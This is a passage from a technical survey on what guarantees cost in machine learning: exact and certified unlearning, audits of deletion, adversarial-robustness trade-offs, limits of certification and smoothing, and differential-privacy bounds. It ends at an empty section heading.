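*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known shortcut, SISA. SISA divides the training data at random into shards, trains a separate network on each, and has the networks vote on every answer. Each record affects only one network, so after a deletion the provider retrains only that network. The deletion is exact because none of the resulting networks was trained on the deleted record.

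Suppose 10 shards hold 5,000 images each. Deleting one image means retraining on 4,999 images instead of 49,999, a tenth of the work. But further requests will usually affect other shards. If the provider handles K requests together and has S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K.

With 10 shards, the expected share that must be retrained is 10 percent for one request, 41 percent for a batch of five, 65 percent for ten and 96 percent for 30. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA takes as long as full retraining beyond about three requests per shard. Handling requests one at a time takes a tenth of the computation of full retraining for each, so ten requests take as much as one full retraining, which could have dealt with all ten together.

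The provider can reduce retraining a little further by adding each shard's data in stages and storing a copy of the network before each stage. After a deletion, training restarts from the last copy stored before the record was added. The later stages process the most data, so the method saves at most a third of the work on average.

Voting recovers only part of the accuracy each network loses by learning from less data. On three easy tasks, including handwritten digits, accuracy fell by more than 5 points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, where a single network reached 76.2 percent accuracy, the average loss was 18.8 points. Pretraining helped here too. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by only about 4 points with 10 shards, but the guarantee then did not cover the ImageNet pictures.

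Li, Thuraisingham and Wei retested SISA on CIFAR-10 without pretraining and got worse results. With five shards, accuracy was 83.8 percent instead of 93.2, or 2.4 times as many errors. Deleting 1,000 images took 96.5 percent as long as full retraining, because the images came from every shard. To stay within three requests per shard, the provider would have needed 334 shards of about 150 images each, and 150 images are far too few to train a good network. SISA therefore suits a provider with a very large dataset and few requests. That may be common, since Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that people ask to delete only about one record in a million.

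The guarantee also depends on how people choose what to delete. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, point out that SISA's deletion is exact only if the requests don't depend on the model's outputs. If people query the published model and withdraw their records when it seems to have memorised them, their requests depend partly on how the data was randomly split into shards. The set of remaining records then carries information about that split, and the networks no longer statistically match ones retrained from scratch. Gupta and colleagues restore a guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another and using differential privacy to hide the split.

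### Exact deletion from fine-tuned models

Training dozens of separate large language models would be far too expensive, so newer exact methods leave the pretrained model fixed and isolate only what it learns in fine-tuning. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use LoRA, the small trainable modules that also appear in private fine-tuning. Their method, S3T, works as follows when the data has four slices:

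1. Train the modules in the top part of the model on slice 1, then freeze them.
2. Train the modules in the next part on slices 1 and 2, then freeze those too.
3. Continue downwards, adding one slice each time.
4. If someone withdraws a record from slice 3, switch off the third and fourth sets of modules. The first two sets never used slice 3, so they contain no trace of the record.

Switching off modules takes almost no time, but discards what they learned from everyone else's records. When slice 1 is trained first, a deletion from it disables every module. The provider therefore trains several copies in advance, each with the slices in a different order. If slice 1 is last in one copy, that copy keeps three of its four sets of modules.

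Before any deletions, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way scored higher than an ordinarily fine-tuned one on three of eight benchmarks and at most 0.5 points lower on the rest. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller model, S3T handled 1,000 deletions 25 times faster than retraining after every request and 2.8 times faster than SISA. These speedups appear to leave out the time spent training the extra copies at the start. A provider that waits and retrains once for many requests would save much less by switching to S3T.

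Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, study how to delete data that comes in groups, such as all the tweets by one person. The provider fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each person's data, records how much each weight changed, and adds all the changes to the original model. To delete one person's data, it repeats that person's fine-tuning and subtracts the resulting changes. With 500 people, this took about 1/250 as much computation as fine-tuning again on everyone else's pooled data.

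Simply merging hundreds of copies harms accuracy because their weight changes conflict. Kuo and colleagues therefore assign each weight a random direction before training and allow it to move only that way. They also store a mask for each person, which lists the weights that moved in that person's copy, and apply it when the model serves that person. On the tweets, a classification task, this matched the accuracy of pooled fine-tuning without increasing the computation needed for deletion. But each mask takes up a thirty-second of the model's size, so 500 people require about 17 times as much storage as the model alone. Repeating someone's fine-tuning must also reproduce every weight exactly, which requires the same random seeds, software and hardware.

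Neither method can remove a document from the pretraining data, which is where a language model gets most of its knowledge.

### Correcting the weights of a simple model

In 2020, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed how to correct a trained model's weights directly instead of retraining any part of it. Their method, certified removal, works for convex models such as logistic regression, whose training error has a single lowest point. Deleting a record shifts that point slightly, and the provider can estimate its new position.

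Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error on each record is half the squared distance between w and the record's value. Training on the records 1, 2, 3 and 10 sets w to their mean, 4, and then someone withdraws the record with value 10.

1. Calculate the gradient of the error on the remaining records: (4 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 6.
2. Calculate the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as w changes. Each record contributes 1, so it is 3.
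3. Divide the gradient by the curvature and subtract the result from w, which gives 4 − 6/3 = 2.

Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 would also give 2. This calculation is a Newton step, and with many weights it becomes

w′ = w − H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient on the remaining data and H is a table of curvatures, one for each pair of weights. In the example, the step is exact because the curvature is the same everywhere. In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step lands slightly off target and leaves a small influence of the deleted record.

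The provider can't measure this error directly without retraining, but it can limit it. At the lowest point the gradient would be zero, so a small leftover gradient means that the weights are close. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, use the standard bound

distance from the retrained weights ≤ length of leftover gradient / μ,

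where μ is the smallest curvature in any direction. If the leftover gradient has length 0.01 and μ is 0.1, the weights are within 0.1 of the ones that retraining would have produced.

Random noise then hides the remaining difference, as in differential privacy. For an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 1 in 100,000, noise with a standard deviation about five times the distance bound, added to each weight, is enough. Guo and colleagues instead add the noise to the training objective and scale it to the bound on the leftover gradient, as *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains. Either way, the noise reduces accuracy. Each further deletion also adds to the possible error, and when the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the provider has to retrain.

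Recent work has reduced the noise that a deletion certificate requires. Differential privacy has to hide a record in every possible dataset, but a deletion certificate only compares two models that share the same remaining data. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that noise scaled to this narrower comparison is enough. Suppose a provider publishes the median of 1,000 values that are all close together. Deleting a few extreme values hardly changes the median, so the certificate needs little noise. Differential privacy would need far more, because the same deletion in some other dataset could change the median a lot. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) addresses computation instead, with a curvature-based algorithm proven to converge faster.

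Newton steps are hard to extend to neural networks. A network's training error has many low points, and retraining might end at a different one. The curvature table is also too large, with about 120 trillion entries for a network with 11 million weights. Guo and colleagues therefore applied their method to a simple classifier on top of a network trained on public data or with differential privacy.

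### How many records can a provider delete?

In 2021, Ayush Sekhari and colleagues defined a model's *deletion capacity* as the largest number of records that a provider can delete while keeping the certificate valid and the expected error on new data within a small fixed margin of the best possible. For convex models with n training records and d weights, they found a method whose capacity grows in proportion to n/d^(1/4). Differential privacy alone guarantees only about n/d^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, with a million records and 10,000 weights, their method allows 100,000 deletions, compared with 10,000 under differential privacy alone.

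Differential privacy does worse than deletion methods because its epsilon grows in proportion to the number of withdrawn records. To cover 100 withdrawals with a total epsilon of 1, the original training would need an epsilon of 0.01 and a lot of noise. A deletion method can be applied after the records to remove are identified, and it can keep using the rest without protecting them.

For exact methods, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define a similar measure, the *deletion rate*, which is the expected number of requests before the provider has to retrain everything. In a test with five shards of four slices each and no retraining between requests, SISA had no working network left after about 40 requests, while S3T lasted longer. Unlike deletion capacity, this measure sets no minimum for accuracy, so a system can still count as running long after it has become too inaccurate to be useful.

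### Noise for neural networks

Eli Chien and colleagues introduced *Langevin unlearning* in 2024. The provider adds noise at every step of the original training, until the probability distribution of the weights stops changing. After deleting a record, it continues the noisy training on the remaining data. This moves the distribution towards the one that training without the record would have produced, and a proof limits the remaining difference after each step. The proof covers some non-convex models, but it requires the training error to be smooth and the provider to know how smooth it is. This smoothness is hard to calculate for a modern network, so Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues consider the method practical mainly for models like logistic regression (*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, 2025).

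Koloskova and colleagues remove those assumptions. Their main method works on a network trained in any way:

1. Shrink the finished weights, if necessary, to a fixed maximum length.
2. Calculate a gradient from the remaining data and clip it, as in DP-SGD.
3. Take a step along the clipped gradient, shrink the weights slightly, and add noise.
4. Repeat until the proof gives the desired epsilon and delta, which took fewer than 100 steps in their tests.
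5. Fine-tune on the remaining data without noise.

The first step limits how far the network can be from one trained without the deleted records. The later steps apply the same noisy procedure to both networks without using the deleted data, so the noise gradually hides the difference. The certificate compares the result with a retrained network that has gone through the same noisy steps, not with an ordinary retrained network. A procedure that replaced every weight with noise would therefore pass, so the certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

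In one experiment, researchers deleted a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10 from a network with only 20,000 parameters, with an epsilon of 1. The new network reached 40 percent accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18 passes. Reaching 50 percent took 23 passes instead of 30, so the saving was already smaller than at 40 percent. Modern networks score well above 90 percent on this dataset.

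Judging by the settings of one run, little of the original network seems to have survived. Its weights started with a length of at most 20, and the shrinking in the third step halved them each time, so less than a billionth of that length remained after 30 rounds. By the same arithmetic, the clipped gradients contributed a length of at most 0.2 and the noise about 41. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook that of the retrained network after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network had kept useful information, but with those settings the fine-tuning was close to retraining from a new random start.

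*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt such savings. The certificate must hold whatever weights the procedure starts from, including random ones. Suppose a provider starts from the trained network and reaches a certain accuracy 90 percent of the time. With an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, the same procedure started from random weights must reach that accuracy at least 73 percent of the time, in the same number of steps. Starting from random weights is retraining, so unlearning with this kind of certificate can't be much faster than the best way to retrain. A measured saving therefore suggests that the retraining in the comparison was slower than necessary.

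The savings were small in a more realistic test. Koloskova and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and trained three new layers on top. After the deletion, their method reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10 percent faster than retraining those layers. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60 percent accuracy in 32 passes instead of 34. Training the layers with DP-SGD from the start, so that later deletions would need no noise, never reached 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with a very loose epsilon of 50.

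As in private training, noise tends to do more damage in larger networks. Dolgova and Stich applied the method to a small vision transformer, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent. Another 300 steps of ordinary training did not restore it. They modified the method to divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so that the network can adjust before the next block changes. They also scaled the noise to the likely distance between the original and retrained networks, instead of the largest possible distance.

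With both changes, deleting one of CIFAR-10's ten classes took 0.85 minutes and left accuracy at 83.4 percent, compared with 46 minutes and 86.1 percent for retraining. The loss is probably 2.8 points, but the published table seems to mix two ways of measuring accuracy. Some other methods in the table score about 95 percent while getting every image of the deleted class wrong, which is impossible if those images make up a tenth of the test set. If the 83.4 percent excludes the deleted class and the 86.1 percent includes it, the true loss is about 12 points.

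The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The provider can't know the distance to a retrained network without retraining, so Dolgova and Stich estimated it from ten pairs of training runs. Even if all ten distances fall below some limit, a provider can be 95 percent confident only that at least 74 percent of future distances will too. The certificate's delta allows a failure rate of just 1 in 100,000. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that the certificate holds only if the limit does. If later evidence shows that the limit was too low, the provider can recalculate epsilon for the same network, but it may already have released it with less protection than promised.

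### When the computer rounds its numbers

Rounding can undermine proofs of deletion as well as certificates of stability. On a computer, adding a number and later subtracting it doesn't always restore the original value, so the stored weights can drift from the correct ones after many deletions. Zhao and colleagues check the rounded weights that the provider is about to release. They kept a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fixed and deleted records from a final layer with 3,073 weights. That layer is simple enough for them to bound how far its weights can be from the exact result of retraining, including all rounding error.

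In a stress test, Zhao and colleagues' check accepted none of the faulty weights, while a simpler check that relied on the stored numbers accepted almost all of them. Their check takes about one second if the provider updates the necessary records after each deletion, and about 2.6 seconds if the provider starts from scratch. They also found that one common 16-bit number format was too coarse to hold any acceptable weights. The check limits only distance, so a provider that wants an epsilon-delta certificate must still add noise. It also doesn't scale to larger sets of weights, because the records grow with the square of the number of inputs to the layer.

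### What the results add up to

The table lists the main results with measured or calculated savings, compared with retraining.

| Year and method | Guarantee | Model | Accuracy loss | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: SISA, 10 shards | Exact, except for pretraining data | ResNet-50 | About 4 points | Up to 90% for one deletion |
| 2024: S3T | Exact, for fine-tuning data only | 13 billion parameters for accuracy, 86 million for time | At most 0.5 points before deletions | 96% over 1,000 deletions |
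| 2025: SISA retest, 5 shards | Exact | ResNet-18 | 9.4 points | 3.5% for 1,000 deletions |
| 2025: Merging with masks | Exact, for fine-tuning data only | 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters | About none on tweets | Up to 99.6% |
| 2025: Noisy fine-tuning | Certified | 20,000 parameters | None at a target of 50% | 23% |
| 2025: Noisy fine-tuning after pretraining | Certified, except for pretraining data | New layers on ResNet-18 | None at a target of 85% | 10% |
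| 2026: Noise in blocks | Certified if the estimated distance is right | Probably ResNet-18 | 2.8 points, possibly 12 | 98% |

These results don't form a trend because they differ in their guarantees, datasets, number of deletions and way of counting computation. S3T's saving is relative to retraining after every request, while the SISA retest compares one batch of deletions with one retraining. The large savings for language models come with a guarantee that covers only the fine-tuning data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still lists guaranteed forgetting and methods for models with billions of parameters among the field's unsolved problems.

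Providers can delete data much faster if they give up the guarantee. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), the fastest uncertified method took about 8 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 701 seconds for retraining, although other programs were running on the same graphics card. But nothing ensures that such methods remove the data. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei tested one called SCRUB, which took 3 percent of the retraining time and kept accuracy at 92.9 percent. The network classified all 1,000 "deleted" images correctly both before and after deletion, while a network retrained without them got 93.4 percent right.

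### Can an outsider check?

A certificate describes what an algorithm does if the provider runs it correctly. Someone who withdraws a medical scan, perhaps under a legal right to erasure, also wants to know that the provider actually ran it. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider that saves money by announcing a deletion but releasing the same network, or one it has barely changed.

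The final weights can't show whether a record was deleted. In the one-weight example, training on 1, 2 and 3 gives a weight of 2, but so does training on 1 and 3. Someone who sees only the weight can't tell whether the record with the value 2 is still in the data. Neural networks are even harder to check because training involves random choices. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two networks can differ after training on the same data or match after training on different data. In 2022, Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed that a provider can exploit this ambiguity. If a training step used a certain record, the provider can often find other records that give almost the same gradient and claim to have used those instead. They concluded that a provider can prove only which algorithm it ran, and only if it designed the algorithm for outside inspection.

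Testing the network's answers doesn't work well either, because a properly retrained network usually still classifies the deleted image correctly. *PRUNE* instead adds a small patch that forces a wrong answer on the deleted image and is meant to leave all other answers unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues call the method certifiable because an auditor can easily confirm the wrong answer. But this certificate does not show that the network resembles one trained without the image. The image's influence stays in the original weights, and the forced mistake may reveal which image someone withdrew.

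An audit log provides better evidence. Before training, the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which commits the provider to that data without revealing it. During training, it records the random seeds and the order of the records, and saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. An auditor can then repeat any part of the run and compare the results. For a model with a billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, each copy takes 4 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies take 4 terabytes.

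Repeating the whole run takes as much computation as retraining, but spot checks take less. If the provider secretly used a withdrawn record in 200 steps, an auditor who repeats a random 1 percent of the steps has an 87 percent chance of checking at least one of them. SISA also reduces the computation an audit needs, because only one shard's network has changed. However, different computers give slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate small mismatches, and a forged step of the kind Thudi and colleagues described could pass. In 2024, Binchi Zhang and colleagues designed ways for a dishonest provider to pass verification while keeping information from the deleted data.

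Cryptographic proofs close that gap. In a system that Thorsten Eisenhofer and colleagues published in 2025, the provider proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset. After a deletion, it proves that it ran the agreed procedure and that the withdrawn record is not in the new dataset. Anyone can check such a proof quickly, without seeing the data. But producing the proof typically takes thousands of times as long as the calculation itself, because the provider has to translate every multiplication into a form that the proof system can handle. The method is therefore practical for small models or short corrections, but not for retraining a large network.

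The proof also establishes only that the agreed procedure ran. Zhao and colleagues note that if that procedure lets rounding errors build up, the released weights can still be too far from the retrained ones. Neither a log nor a proof can show that the provider hasn't kept another copy of the scan or the old model.

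## Is there a cost that no method can remove?

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but it appears to explain only a small part of the losses that researchers have measured. A guarantee can reduce accuracy because the task itself makes full accuracy and full protection incompatible, because the proof technique is too weak, or because the developer has too little data or computing power. Only a loss caused by the task is permanent. Deletion guarantees cause no such loss, since full retraining satisfies them exactly. Limits such as deletion capacity apply only to methods that avoid retraining.

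### A task where stability must reduce accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which every stable classifier must lose some accuracy. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the class in 95 percent of examples and its opposite in the rest. It also has many weak features, each drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre shifted very slightly from zero towards the correct class.

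Suppose there are 10,000 faint features and the shift is 0.03. Each alone is barely better than a coin toss, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign 99.9 percent of the time. An ordinary classifier would therefore use the average and ignore the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95 percent accurate with or without an attack.

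No classifier can achieve the highest possible accuracy on both unaltered and attacked data, because the attacked faint features of one class look exactly like the unaltered faint features of the other. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the faint ones point to −1. This kind of conflict occurs in about 5 percent of unaltered examples, where the faint features are right, and in about 95 percent of attacked examples, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so if it gets the unaltered conflicts right, it gets 19 times as many attacked ones wrong.

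Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier's accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times its error rate on unaltered data. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy on unaltered data can therefore have at most 19 percent under attack, and one with 96 percent can have at most 76 percent. The most robust classifier has 95 percent accuracy both on unaltered data and under attack. It loses almost 5 points of accuracy on unaltered data, which even unlimited data and computing power would not recover.

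### Are photographs like that?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that photographs of different classes are too far apart for this to happen. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest image of another class, measuring distance by the largest change to any one pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212, more than twice the usual attack radius of 0.031 (8/255). Street-view house numbers of different classes were at least 0.094 apart after the researchers set aside three duplicate or noisy images.

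They also proved that separation makes a perfect classifier possible. One such classifier measures how far an image is from the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. If the classes are 0.212 apart, a cat photograph changed by less than 0.106 is still less than 0.106 from a cat image and more than 0.106 from every other class, so its label can't change. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

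The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that its condition holds. The imaginary classifier would require every image that could belong to a class, while Yang and colleagues measured only the images in each dataset. They acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy on new images. Their distance measure also uses only the one value of 3,072 that differs most between two images, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one value.

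Data from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test, even though the trade-off in that task is unavoidable. With 10,000 faint features and 50,000 examples, any two examples would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, and the test requires a distance of only 0.12, twice the attacker's radius.

Yang and colleagues' training experiments are more convincing. An adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93 percent of CIFAR-10's training images but only 44 percent of its test images. The network had enough capacity to be robust on its training images, but it generalised badly. Prach and Lampert later found the same for certified networks. Better training can reduce this kind of loss. On the house-number images, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. With one robust training method, this cut the loss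 of standard accuracy from 4.0 to 2.6 points and raised accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 percent.

Later progress also supports them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for uncertified robustness, lists a 2018 network with 87.1 percent standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.0 percent under attack. The leading network, from 2024, has 93.7 and 73.7 percent. Both figures rose, so most of the loss in 2018 can't have been permanent. But according to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten leading robust networks still average about 5 to 6 points less standard accuracy than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, and 15 to 22 points less on CIFAR-100.

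### How far scale can go

The 2024 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. They let B and E depend on how realistic the generated images were, so that they could predict the result of training on perfect ones.

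The formula helped them choose efficient settings for their record network, which took more than 10²¹ operations to train. It also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre chips.

That figure is extrapolated by a factor of almost a billion from one dataset and one family of networks. It applies to current adversarial training, and a better algorithm could need far less. Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of either the plateau or the computation. The record still stood in April 2026. One challenger scored 75.3 percent in the standard test, but stronger attacks reduced this to 73.1 percent.

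### Attacked images that mislead people

The plateau may exist because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The researchers classed 727 as invalid because too few of these viewers recognised the original class. Some of the 727 showed nothing clear. In 39 percent of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a deer in an image labelled "horse".

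This happens because a robust network ignores most faint patterns, so to fool it, an attack has to change the shapes and shading that people also rely on. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture, a change of 8/255 can be enough to do this. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal demonstration in which an audience misread two attacked images just as a network had.

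If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted plateau. The match is suggestive at best, because all three people belonged to the research team and the attacks targeted the network. Attacks designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further. Still, the invalid images show that stability has a permanent drawback. A classifier that is stable on such an image has to keep answering "horse" when people see a deer. The pixel distances that Yang and colleagues measured would not reveal this problem, because an altered horse can look like a deer without being close to any deer photograph in the dataset.

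At 8/255, the best certified accuracy has stalled at about 42 percent, and these figures allow a rough division of the missing 58 points. About 32 separate the best certified network from the best uncertified one, and another 17 separate the uncertified network from people. The remaining 9 or so come from images that people misread. This permanent part is clearly the smallest, although the proof technique probably accounts for fewer than 32 points, because developers trained the certified networks with much less data and computing power than the uncertified one.

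### What intervals cannot prove

Mathematicians have looked for limits in the proof techniques themselves. A simple test case is a network that returns the larger of two numbers, using

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y each range from 0 to 1, so does the answer. But interval analysis gives x − y a range of −1 to 1 and the ReLU a range of 0 to 1, so the total appears to range from 0 to 2. The tightest method that treats each neuron separately encloses the ReLU in a triangle, which lowers the upper limit to 1.5, still above the true limit of 1. Redesigning the network can't fully solve this, because Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network that computes the function allows such a method to find the exact range for every input region.

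Treating neurons together isn't enough either. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even the best method that considers whole layers at once can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount on some networks. But they also showed that the problem can be avoided if the verifier splits the input region into pieces, or if the developer adds carefully chosen neurons that leave the network's answers unchanged. The obstacle is therefore a limit of the technique that can be removed with extra computation.

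In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that interval analysis is limited even for three points on a line. No ReLU network can classify them so that interval analysis proves every stable region the points allow. The limits are stricter for networks with one hidden layer. If points lie 2 apart and alternate between two classes, interval analysis can't certify a radius of 0.5 around every point in a set of nine, or 0.1 around every point in a set of 25, although networks that are stable at those radii exist.

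Mirman and colleagues seem to go too far in believing that their results explain why certified networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) had already proved that for any continuous function, some network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds. The two theorems are compatible because the three-point result requires proofs right up to where neighbouring regions meet, where even a tiny error matters. If there is a gap between the classes, nearly exact bounds are good enough. Such networks may be enormous or hard to find through training, but interval analysis doesn't rule them out.

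### The shrinking radius of smoothing

Randomized smoothing has a clearer limit. Its certificates cover changes of a given Euclidean length, and the more pixels an image has, the less each one can change within that length. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the radius per pixel as

radius = σ/(2√d) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

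which is the earlier smoothing formula divided by the square root of d, the number of values in the image.

With a sigma of 0.5 and a 90 percent vote, the Euclidean radius is 0.64 for an image of any size. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this radius allows a change of 2.9/255 to every value. On a full-size ImageNet photograph, where d is 150,528, it allows only 0.4/255. To certify 8/255 on ImageNet with the same vote, sigma would have to be about 9.5 times the range from black to white, which is too much noise for any classifier to recognise anything.

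Other kinds of noise don't help much. Kumar and colleagues proved that if each pixel gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, the radius still shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For a 90 percent vote, their upper bound on the radius is only about 1.7 times the Gaussian radius. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion for any noise distribution that has to work with every classifier.

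These theorems assume the worst classifier consistent with the votes, so they don't show that a particular network is fragile. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains that the limit applies to methods that use only how often the classifier is right under noise. One earlier method used more information about the classifier and proved larger radii, but it was 100 times slower. Exact proofs don't use votes, which is why they can certify 8/255 on some CIFAR-10 images.

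### The price of privacy in convex problems

For privacy, the best-known lower bound comes from Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta, who proved it in 2014. It covers convex models such as logistic regression. If the model has d weights and n training records, no differentially private method can guarantee an excess loss much below

√d / (n × ε).

The excess loss is the private model's average loss minus the lowest possible average loss. The formula leaves out constants and assumes that the weight vector has length at most 1 and that the loss changes at a limited rate. Bassily and colleagues also showed that adding noise to gradients comes close to this bound, so no general method can do much better.

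For a model with a million weights, 100,000 records and an epsilon of 1, the bound is 1,000/100,000, or 0.01. With four times as many records, it falls to 0.0025. Sampling error, which every model has, is roughly 1/√n and falls only from 0.0032 to 0.0016. More data therefore reduces the excess loss from privacy faster than it reduces sampling error. Alternatively, the developer could use the extra records to lower epsilon from 1 to 0.25 and keep the excess loss at 0.01. For a fixed dataset, no method can beat the bound in general, but the bound approaches zero as n grows.

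The bound also doesn't predict how well private training will work on current neural networks, because their training loss isn't convex. The theory fits best when a developer trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, because that problem is usually convex. Even then, the proof relies on a dataset designed to be as difficult as possible, and real data may be much easier. In 2021, Shuang Song and colleagues showed that for models like logistic regression, d can be replaced by the number of independent directions in which the records vary. If a million-weight model's records vary in only 100 directions, the excess loss can be 100 times smaller.

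### Why rare cases must be memorized

In 2019, Vitaly Feldman made an argument that requires neither convexity nor specially designed data. Many datasets have a few common types of example and a long tail of rare ones. When a type appears only once, the learner can't distinguish a meaningless oddity from the only example of something that will come up again. If the tail is long enough, ignoring such records causes many errors on new data, so the most accurate learner has to memorize them. Feldman defines memorization as how much including a record in the training data raises the chance of predicting its label correctly, and differential privacy limits that increase.

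Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, 1,000 of which are the only examples of their conditions. Each of these conditions affects 1 in 10,000 future patients, so together they account for 10 percent of future patients. As in the earlier example of a rare scan, if a network with an epsilon of 1 would recognise a condition 10 percent of the time without its scan, it can recognise it at most 27 percent of the time with the scan. An ordinary network that learned every condition from its one scan would be right about all of these patients. The private network would be wrong about at least 73 percent of them, which lowers its overall accuracy by at least 7.3 points, whatever its architecture or training method.

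The limit loosens quickly with more examples or a larger epsilon. The table gives the highest recognition rate, in percent, that the privacy inequality allows in this example if delta is negligible.

| Scans of the condition | Epsilon 0.5 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 3 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 27 | 96 | over 99.9 |
| 2 | 27 | 73 | 99.8 | over 99.9 |
| 3 | 45 | 90 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

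At an epsilon of 8, the inequality permits almost perfect recognition even from one scan. It therefore can't explain why private networks trained without outside photographs are about 9 points less accurate than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 at that epsilon. Most of that loss probably comes from DP-SGD and the small number of images, so better methods or more data could reduce it.

Outside knowledge also loosens the limit. If public pretraining let the network recognise a condition half the time, adding one private scan at an epsilon of 1 could raise the rate to 82 percent instead of 27. The argument does not apply if every type appears many times in the data, as is roughly true of handwritten digits. In 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that memorization substantially improved accuracy on new images in several standard benchmarks, which suggests that long tails are common.

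The loss falls mainly on small groups. With an epsilon of 1, the limit is 27 percent for patients whose condition appears in one training scan, but 90 percent for those whose condition appears in three. Feldman used this argument to explain an effect that Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had measured in 2019. They trained a network to classify faces by gender and found that DP-SGD reduced its accuracy more for darker-skinned people, who were underrepresented in the data and for whom the network was already less accurate without DP-SGD. Rare examples often have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most, and there are too few of them to outweigh the noise. Overall accuracy can hide a small group's loss. If a group makes up 2 percent of patients and accuracy for them falls by 30 points, the hospital's average falls by only 0.6 points.

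## Is the cost falling, and what has made it fall?

The cost has fallen on every benchmark with a usable record of results, but the best results on most of them have barely improved since 2023. The gains came from better training methods, larger models, extra data, tighter proofs and, in some cases, weaker guarantees. Even so, models with guarantees are not clearly catching up with the best ordinary models, which are now applied to harder tasks.

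### The record side by side

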